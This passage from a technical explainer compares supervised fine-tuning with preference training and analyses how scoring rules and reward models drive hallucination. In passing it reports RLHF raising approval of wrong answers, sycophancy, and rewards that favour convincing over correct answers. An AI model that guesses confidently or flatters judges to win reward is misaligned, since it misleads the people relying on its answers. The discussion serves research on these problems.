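Judges preferred the system's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. This is further evidence that a model can beat the average demonstrator, though by a small margin. New contractors, given only brief instructions, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

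The team expected that a model trained only by imitation wouldn't be preferred to its demonstrators more than 50% of the time, though they allowed that a less noisy copy might be. The SFT model's results help to check this. Judges preferred the best-of-64 system to the SFT model 68% of the time, and they preferred a version trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT model 58% of the time. The two comparisons marked "implied" in the table are estimates made by combining these figures through the Bradley-Terry model.

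| Model with 175 billion parameters | Against the SFT model | Against the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% | 37% (implied) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 45% (implied) |
| Best of 64 SFT answers | 68% | 56% (measured) |

If these estimates are right, the SFT model and the model trained with reinforcement learning both did worse than the demonstrators. A system with no training beyond SFT did better than them because a reward model trained on human judgements chose from its 64 attempts.

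Estimates that combine win rates like this are only approximate. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, InstructGPT beat their SFT baseline 73.4% of the time, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, beat the same baseline 29.8% of the time. From these figures, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but InstructGPT won 78% of their direct comparisons.

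Nakano and colleagues also found that a carelessly tuned SFT model can make preference training look better than it is. Choosing its number of training passes and sampling temperature more carefully closed much of the gap they first saw between SFT and reinforcement learning.

More demonstrations might also have helped, but slowly. Doubling their number raised the SFT model's average reward by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a one-point advantage corresponds to a 73% win rate. Best-of-64 sampling added about 0.75 points. Matching that would take nearly six doublings at the same rate, or over 300,000 demonstrations. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and a model trained to imitate its demonstrators should level off near their average. Still, it suggests that paying people to write enough demonstrations for the same improvement would have been expensive.

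### InstructGPT against its SFT model

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate is good evidence that preference training can improve on the SFT model it starts from. InstructGPT also won on a somewhat different standard from the one its reward model had learned. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

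If the Bradley-Terry model holds, InstructGPT was also ahead of its human demonstrators as long as they beat the SFT model less than 73.4% of the time, which is how often InstructGPT beat it. The Reddit posters beat a large SFT model 57% of the time, and the estimate for WebGPT's demonstrators is 63%. If InstructGPT's contractors also beat the SFT model 63% of the time, they would have lost to InstructGPT in about 62% of comparisons. This is a guess, because InstructGPT's prompts covered a much wider range of tasks than either of those experiments. The reward scores can't settle the question because training itself pushes them up.

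A better-known result is that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This comparison shows the value of the whole procedure, including the demonstrations, since GPT-3 had no fine-tuning on instructions. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

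### What the Llama 2 team measured

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) argue in *Llama 2* that the skill of the best annotators limits what a model can learn from demonstrations, but that preference training can take it further because people can recognise answers better than any they could write. They offer this as an explanation of their experience, and their measurements support only parts of it.

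To check the quality of its demonstrations, the team examined 180 examples by hand and compared the annotators' answers with the SFT model's. The model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. The team then stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved its annotation effort to comparisons, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million.

That check was small, and the paper gives no win rate for it. It also didn't test preference training, since the model had only been through SFT. The averaging argument predicts that a model trained only to imitate its demonstrators will roughly match them. To test the proposed cap, the team would have had to compare the model with its best annotators, before and after preference training.

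Touvron and colleagues collected useful evidence about judging. They had annotators record how much better their chosen answer was, and they checked how often the rankings from their reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choices.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
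| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

On the closest pairs, the reward model did barely better than chance, and people also agreed with one another less when answers were similar. Even if people can judge answers that are better than they could write themselves, their judgements may become less informative as a model improves and its good answers become harder to tell apart, which could slow progress. Stiennon and colleagues saw a sign of this when two contractors agreed on 70.8% of pairs written by their larger SFT model but on only 60.4% of pairs written by the RLHF model, though the second figure has a standard error of about six points.

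### Copying the judge's choices

Developers can do preference training with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They sample several answers to each prompt from the model, use a reward model to select the best one, and fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Touvron and colleagues call this rejection sampling fine-tuning.

Take again the demonstrators whose answers had a quality of 4, 3, 2 or 1, and a model that copies them perfectly. Suppose that the model writes four answers to each prompt, a perfect judge picks the best, and a new model copies the winners perfectly. Repeating this gives:

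| | Quality 4 | Quality 3 | Quality 2 | Quality 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the demonstrators | 2% | 18% | 60% | 20% | 2.02 |
| After one round | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.2% | 2.67 |
| After two rounds | 28% | 70% | 3% | about 0 | 3.25 |
| After three rounds | 73% | 27% | about 0 | about 0 | 3.73 |

The second round picks the best of four answers that were each already the best of four, so it is equivalent to picking the best of 16 original answers, and three rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 64. Every round uses the ordinary SFT loss, because the judge selects the answers before the model is trained to copy them.

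Through the fourth version of the Llama 2 chat model, the Llama 2 team used only rejection sampling for preference training, fine-tuning on the sampled answers that a reward model scored highest. The team later added PPO on top. It sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the highest-scoring ones, so the smaller models benefited from a stronger demonstrator as well as the reward model. The third version, trained only on the highest-scoring answers from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team reported that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, but published no figures.

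Two other results suggest that the judgement matters more than the algorithm that applies it. Stiennon and colleagues reported that, at the same average reward, best-of-n sampling and PPO produced summaries of similar quality. In the WebGPT experiment, best-of-64 sampling did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and combining the two added little. But best-of-64 used far more computation for each answer and could visit many websites before committing to one. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers written by SFT models and best-of-n systems, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit.

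The choice of algorithm can still affect the results. Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points on Reddit summaries, although both relied on the same human judgements.

### A better teacher instead of a judge

If the judge knows more than the demonstrators, it might be simpler to have the judge write the demonstrations. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this with language models in both roles. (This is a different group from the Sharma and colleagues who studied sycophancy.)

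Many open models at the time learned first from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences supplied by GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage looked like evidence for preference training, but GPT-4 was also simply the better model. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained several open models on the same set of prompts in different ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
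- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The second method beat the first for every model, often by more than ten points, but the third matched or beat the second. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and supplied the preferences, the DPO stage added little or nothing. Repeating the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

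The setup should have favoured preference training, since the same model, with the same instructions, supplied the preferences and judged the results. That makes SFT's good performance more convincing. But the experiments used one round of offline DPO, in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair. They don't show what repeated training on the model's own answers could have achieved.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues explain the result with a simple simulation. There are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The judge ranks every pair correctly, but the pairs contain only the student's answers, which include hardly any of the best ones. Preference training improves the student but leaves it below the teacher's level, while copying the teacher brings it to that level. The result could reverse if the student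 sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, because preference training could then make those answers more common.

When Mistral 7B and the much weaker Llama 7B were trained with DPO, their win rates depended much more on which model was trained than on which of the two had written the answers. Mistral reached 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama's. Llama reached only 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Weak answers were therefore not always the main limit on performance, which is consistent with Geng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from answers weaker than its own.

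These experiments seriously challenge claims that AI feedback works better than demonstrations. They challenge the human experiments less, because a model can copy GPT-4 only once GPT-4 exists. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on preferences, so its answers carry over some of the benefit of that training.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. GPT-4 writes good answers as easily as it judges them, but a contractor who lacks the time, knowledge or incentive to write a detailed answer may still prefer one when reading it. Comparing two answers can also take a language model more computation than writing one, because it has to read both first. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Testing it would require the experiment that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford.

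### New ability or greater reliability

A preference-trained model may also beat its demonstrators without being able to do anything new, if training only makes the best answers it could already give more common. Scores after each training stage can't show whether this has happened. For instance, Olmo 3's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose after every stage, and the stages after SFT fixed about a third of the failures that remained after SFT. The model could have learned to solve harder problems, or it could have become more consistent on problems it already solved some of the time.

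Researchers try to separate these explanations with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Training can make a model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. After training, it solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the expected score from 1% to 60%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is expected to solve 92% of the problems, while the trained model still solves only 60%.

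Real models have shown a milder version of this pattern. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their reinforcement-learning versions when both get many attempts (reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning sometimes narrowed the set of problems a model could solve. Most of this research uses rewards that a program can check, so it applies to preference training only by analogy, though both kinds of training work by making high-scoring answers more common.

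*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always took the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model. On average, 23.5% of the answers were right, and the model solved all 29 problems at least once. For these problems, training had made an existing ability reliable. The sample is small, though, and the problems are easy by current standards.

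Reinforcement learning can't make correct answers more common if the model never writes any. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof of this limit. In practice, a language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the limit depends on how many attempts a developer can run. The survey also reports that training a model to copy a stronger teacher does increase the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts.

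Other results suggest that training can sometimes add ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the researchers trained one model for another 2,000 steps after its accuracy appeared to have levelled off. Its accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that the model had learned more than the required answer format. The researchers interpret this as a modest improvement in reasoning, although part of the rise could come from greater reliability.

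Evidence from tool use is stronger. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares language models that search for information before they answer. The trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks. Training made some of the base model's existing strategies more common, and most of the improvement came from how the model used the information it found.

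Making existing strategies more common can have this effect when a task has many steps. Suppose a task needs five correct steps in a row, and the base model can already do each one, but only 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so it has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model completes the task about 3% of the time and will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

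## Hallucination under the two kinds of training

A model's reliability also depends on how it handles questions it can't answer. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model can avoid one by knowing more, leaving out a doubtful detail, or admitting that it doesn't know. A low error rate could come from any of these, and a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates. A fair comparison between SFT and preference training therefore needs to show how often each model is right, is wrong, and abstains, and how much detail it gives.

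### False statements before fine-tuning

Base models hallucinate before anyone fine-tunes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that we should expect this even if every sentence in the pretraining data is true. Their proof uses the model's probabilities to judge statements. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and some false ($\mathcal{E}$). Build a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors chosen at random, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of items this rule gets wrong, the model's own rate of writing false statements is at least

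$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and in the training text. It measures miscalibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

Suppose a model must state the birthday of somebody it has never read about. It gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

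Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. Base models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear again and again.

A model could avoid the bound by saying "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the text it learned from, and $\delta$ would be large. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach the model to stop matching that text in this respect, but SFT may teach it the opposite.

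### What a correct demonstration can teach by accident

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictures a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts. Fine-tuning on a small dataset adds few facts to the graph and mostly teaches the model how to use it. If a contractor answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi" in a demonstration, and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to look up facts in the graph and report them. If another demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and that film isn't in the graph, the model learns to produce a plausible title because it has no fact to look up.

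Both of the contractor's answers are true. The problem arises because the contractor doesn't know which facts the model has learned. The opposite mismatch can also occur when a contractor writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, which teaches the model to withhold information.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument at more length and applies it only to questions that the model must answer from memory. Summarising a supplied text doesn't depend on stored facts, and a request for a story about a bear and a seal has no true answer. Goldberg argues that when the model doesn't know the contractor's answer to a factual question, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use. Or it may generalise from the example, as developers want it to, but then it learns to make things up.

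The same problem arises when developers train a small model on a larger model's answers, a popular practice when Goldberg wrote. The small model copies confident answers to questions it can't answer itself, and may also copy the larger model's "I don't know" on subjects the small model knows better.

One reader of Goldberg's note objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters also changes its stored facts, so a demonstration about "Solo" makes the model more likely to give the right title next time. That is true for the film in the demonstration, but the objection doesn't address what the model will do when someone asks about a film that appears in neither its pretraining data nor its demonstrations.

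### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how models respond to unfamiliar questions. They proposed that when a model can't work out the answers to some of its training questions, it learns the single response pattern that gives the lowest loss across those questions, and then gives this blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

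Suppose contractors always answer questions about birthdays with the true date, and the model has learned none of the dates. Its loss is lowest, at 5.9 per answer, when it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days. Giving any probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss, since no contractor wrote it. If the contractors wrote "I don't know" for 30% of these questions, and the model couldn't tell which ones, it would minimize its loss by abstaining 30% of the time and inventing a date the other 70%.

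The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the trivia collection TriviaQA. They identified unfamiliar TriviaQA questions by having the pretrained model answer each one 12 times and counting the wrong answers. They then changed only the demonstrations for unfamiliar questions.

An experiment on MMLU used two versions of the training data. In the first, the correct letters for all questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions. This is strong evidence for the blind guess, because there is no other obvious reason for a model to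 prefer B and C on unfamiliar questions.

The TriviaQA experiment is closer to Schulman's argument. It used three versions of the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | On unfamiliar new questions, the model |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | gives more and more wrong answers |
| The true answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | increasingly says "I don't know" |
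| The same number of "I don't know" answers, not matched to what the model knows | abstains about as often as on familiar questions |

The first row supports Schulman, because the model learned to answer unfamiliar questions wrongly even though all the demonstrations were true. The third row supports another part of his argument, that demonstrations of uncertainty teach a model to express doubt but not when to express it.

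The second row is harder to reconcile with Goldberg's conclusion that training for truthful answers "must" use reinforcement learning. Once the researchers had found out which questions the model could answer, ordinary SFT taught it to abstain on the others. For short trivia questions, finding this out takes only a dozen samples and an answer key, although Goldberg assumed it couldn't be done.

This SFT involves more than copying, however, because someone had to sample the model's own answers and judge them before anyone could write the demonstrations. Similarly, in rejection sampling, a judge picks the answers that the model then learns to copy. Ordinary demonstrations lack information about the model itself, and including that information seems to matter more than which training loss is used.

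The effect of unfamiliar facts can also depend on how long training lasts. Kalai and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. This may be because the model first learns the general behaviour of answering questions and only later fits the particular answers it didn't know. If so, stopping early would avoid some of the increase. The same explanation would also help explain why SFT models aren't always worse than base models.

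### When a guess is worth the risk

Reinforcement learning tests what the model actually knows, because the model has to answer for itself. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $c$ | Answering pays above | Average reward for a 60% guess |
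|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess, even with a one in 365 chance of being right. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) An equivalent rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know", so the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

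With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't need to know which facts the model has learned. Confident answers gain points if right and lose points if wrong, so training can find the boundary between what the model knows and what it doesn't. Schulman proposed using SFT to give the model examples of admitting doubt or challenging a false premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The SFT stage is necessary because, as Goldberg notes, reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it.

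Kang and colleagues tried two reward rules on the same kinds of question. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 points for abstaining, while the second gave abstentions a score of zero. On a four-option question, a random guess earns $0.25\times2 - 0.75\times3 = -1.75$ on average, which is better than −3 but worse than zero, so the first rule favours guessing and the second favours abstaining. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first rule guessed at random, and the one trained with the second declined to answer. Under the second rule, $c$ is effectively 1.5, so a model should answer when it is more than 60% sure.

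Reinforcement learning doesn't reduce hallucination by itself. When the reward treated abstaining as a mistake, reinforcement learning taught the model to guess when it didn't know the answer, as supervised fine-tuning did when it used true answers that were unfamiliar to the model.

*TruthRL* (2025) reports a similar contrast using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The study's binary reward scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while its ternary reward gave 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group average in two example groups of eight answers. The example assumes that a right answer earns 1 under either reward and that the binary reward gives 0 to everything else.

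| | Two abstain, six wrong | Four right, two abstain, two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining, binary reward | 0 | −0.50 |
| Wrong answer, binary reward | 0 | −0.50 |
| Abstaining, ternary reward | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer, ternary reward | −0.25 | −1.25 |

In the first group, none of the model's attempts are right. The model learns nothing from the binary reward, while the ternary reward makes it more likely to abstain. In the second group, the model knows the answer about half the time. Both rewards discourage abstaining, but the ternary one discourages wrong answers more. In the study, the binary reward quickly drove abstentions to nearly zero, while the ternary reward kept them at a meaningful level.

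### Leaving out doubtful details

When a user asks for a biography, the model can usually get some details right, so "I don't know" is rarely the best response. The difficulty is deciding which details to include, and the same rule applies to each one. Suppose the model could mention five facts, with confidence levels of 95%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. If a true fact earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, only the first three are worth including.

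| | All five facts | The three most certain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true facts | 3.25 | 2.55 |
| Expected false facts | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Share true | 65% | 85% |
| Expected reward | 1.25 | 3.75 |

The shorter biography is more accurate but less informative, so a higher share of true facts isn't necessarily an improvement for every reader.

SFT could teach the same restraint, but somebody would have to rewrite each biography to leave out exactly what the model doesn't know. Kang and colleagues consider this too expensive for long answers. This expense is a better argument for reinforcement learning than Goldberg's, because a reward function only has to score what the model writes.

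The researchers tested it on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. The baseline was Llama 2 7B after SFT on existing biographies and plots. From this baseline, they trained two more models with reinforcement learning, each using a different reward model. They used FActScore, an automatic tool that looks up the individual claims in a text, both to label answers for the reward models and to measure the results. The percentages are the average share of claims that were true.

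| | SFT | Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model in the last column gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, however unfamiliar the subject was, so its result didn't come from saying almost nothing. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model after reinforcement learning called it a series of short films with puppets. That answer is much vaguer and much closer to the truth, though still slightly wrong, because *Sam and Friends* was a television show.

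The large gap between the two reward models comes from a problem like the one Schulman described. GPT-3.5 has learned facts that Llama hasn't, so its answers contain true details that the Llama-based reward model can't verify. Because those answers still received high scores in training, the reward model learned to score unfamiliar details highly, and so it overrated false ones. When the training answers came from Llama itself, unfamiliar details were usually wrong and had low scores, so the reward model learned to score them low. Kang and colleagues call this second kind of reward model conservative. They argue that overrating a false claim does more harm than underrating a true one, because the policy will repeat whatever the reward model overrates.

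On both tasks, changing whose answers the reward model learned from improved results more than reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model did. Here too, the source of the training text matters as much as the kind of training signal.

The comparison with SFT is uneven because only reinforcement learning had access to FActScore's labels, which contain information about which claims are true. A fairer baseline would sample several biographies from the SFT model, use the same labels to pick the most accurate, and fine-tune on those. FActScore also measured the results, so its errors could have favored the models trained on its labels.

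### Judges who can't check the facts

Most preference training relies on people or language models who compare answers, and they often can't look up every claim. This changes the scoring rule. Suppose a judge notices that a wrong answer is wrong with probability $d$, and otherwise rewards it as if it were right. Answering then pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{(1+c)\,d}.$$

With a perfect judge ($d=1$), this is the earlier rule. A penalty of 3 is meant to require 75% confidence, but the threshold falls to 69% if the judge catches 80% of wrong answers, and to 50% if the judge catches half. In OpenAI's experiment with misleading summaries, people found the planted flaw only 27% of the time, and at that rate the threshold would be 7%. If the judge catches a quarter of errors or fewer, the model gets its best expected score by guessing every time.

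A harsher penalty can compensate for the errors a judge misses. If the judge catches half the errors, a penalty of 7 restores the 75% threshold. But the developer has to know how often the judge misses errors, and that rate will differ between subjects.

Schulman raised another difficulty in his talk, which is that ranking answers shows which one is better but not by how much. OpenAI's guidance, for example, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. That ranking is the same for every positive value of $c$, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

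The Bradley-Terry model does produce gaps between scores, but it gets them from how consistently judges choose. Suppose judges prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time, because some of them don't spot the mistake. The first gap is 2.94 points and the second 0.99, so the model should answer whenever it is more than

$$\frac{0.99}{2.94+0.99} \approx 25\%$$

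sure. These judges usually prefer honesty to error, and yet they would train a model to give answers that are wrong up to three-quarters of the time. If the two percentages were the other way round, the threshold would be 75%.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer fluent, certain answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. Schulman described the current reward as "what's convincing, what sounds right". The experiments in which RLHF raised approval of wrong answers are consistent with this, as is the related problem of sycophancy. So the case for preference training on questions of fact is strongest when the reward comes from checking the answer against a source, and much weaker when it comes from a quick human impression.

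### InstructGPT and Llama 2

The InstructGPT paper provides some evidence against Schulman's side. It emphasises that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. But a reader who replied to Goldberg pointed out that a chart in the same paper shows the SFT models hallucinating less than the models trained with RLHF. On that measure, the reinforcement learning stage undid part of the benefit of SFT.

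Another reader replied that the chart combines models of different sizes. According to this reader, the paper's appendix shows that SFT had the advantage only among the 175-billion-parameter models, and by a smaller margin than RLHF's advantages in following instructions and constraints. This makes the result less general, but the largest model is the one OpenAI cared most about.

The InstructGPT figures come from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, whereas Schulman's argument concerns facts the model has to recall. A contractor who summarises a passage isn't using knowledge the model lacks, since the passage is in the prompt, and Goldberg expects SFT to work well there. The result therefore refutes the broad claim that RLHF always reduces hallucination compared with SFT, but not the claim that unfamiliar demonstrations teach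 guessing. The contractors who compared answers for training put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded details that weren't in the passage, though the chart can't show whether this caused the result.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, rose from 50.18 before fine-tuning to 64.14 in the final chat model. The final model had been through both SFT and preference training, so the gain could have come from either.

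TruthfulQA also measures a different kind of error. If many web pages repeat a myth, the model has seen both the myth and the correction, and fine-tuning can teach it to prefer the correction. Fine-tuning can't do this for a birthday that appears nowhere in the data. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training, including RLHF and DPO, reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their explanation for why hallucination persists is mainly about missing facts like the birthday.

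### Calibration after reinforcement learning

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 60% of the answers it gives a 60% probability should be correct. Pretraining encourages this, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning.

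Part of this change follows from the RLHF objective, even if the judges make no mistakes. Suppose a model thinks A has a 60% chance of being right and B 40%, and it chooses each letter with that probability. A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.4. At $\beta=0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or 7.4, so the trained policy chooses A 92% of the time. A is still right only 60% of the time, so the policy's probabilities overstate A's chance of being right.

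The model has also become more accurate. When it chose letters in proportion to its beliefs, it was right 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and the trained policy is right 58% of the time. A model can therefore lose calibration in this sense without hallucinating more. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, which also makes a model choose its favourite answer more often. But token probabilities become less useful as a warning sign, because the policy now gives over 90% to answers it merely prefers as well as to answers it is sure of.

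In a second, behavioural sense, a model is calibrated if it answers when it is likely to be right and abstains when it isn't. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. To fix this, he proposes the three-way rule, which gives a point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. A model trained under that rule could have badly calibrated token probabilities and still abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

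Kalai and colleagues' bound implies that a model that never makes errors must be miscalibrated in their technical sense. Their example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Its outputs are distributed very differently from ordinary text, which is desirable in a reference tool even though it would be a serious fault in a base model. A drop in calibration after reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to show that the training made a model worse. Developers also need to see how often the model makes errors and how often it abstains.

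### How tests reward guessing

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, datasets and training methods, so a benchmark works like a reward even if no model trains on it directly. In most benchmarks, $c$ is zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

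The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much this matters. They come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the same work. The last three rows of the table show those results rescored with the scoring rule, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
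| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right when it gave an answer | 46% | 24% |
| Score at $c=0$ | 22 | 24 |
| Score at $c=1$ | −4 | −51 |
| Score at $c=3$ | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the other model ahead. At $c=1$, both models score below zero, so a model that abstained from every question would beat them. These are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of preference training. But it shows how a team that picks models by accuracy could discard a reward that was training models to abstain.

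Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*. They used a simple safeguard that requires no training. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. On the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all gave fewer wrong answers with the safeguard, but also fewer right ones.

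If the model answers only when two independent attempts agree, it gives fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. In the earlier example, a single attempt gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. Two attempts are both right 16% of the time and give the same wrong answer 9% of the time. The model abstains the other 75% of the time.

| | Answer once | Answer only if two attempts agree |
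|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 16% |
| Wrong | 60% | 9% |
| Abstains | 0% | 75% |
| Score per 100 questions at $c=0$ | 40 | 16 |
| Score per 100 questions at $c=1$ | −20 | 7 |

The safeguard greatly lowers a model's score on an accuracy benchmark but raises it on a benchmark with a one-point penalty. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake twice, much as a vote among demonstrators fails when they share an error.

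As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. A prompt might say that a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Another might say that errors carry no penalty and the model should make its best guess. They call these open rubrics. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini on the ordinary test because it often abstained. When the prompt stated the rules, it could guess where guessing was worthwhile, and it became more accurate than o4-mini.

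With a stated rule, no one has to choose a single value of $c$ for every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. A model trained with a fixed penalty learns one level of caution for both, whereas a model that has learned to follow a stated penalty can adjust. It can do so only if the prompt includes a penalty, and ordinary users rarely include one.

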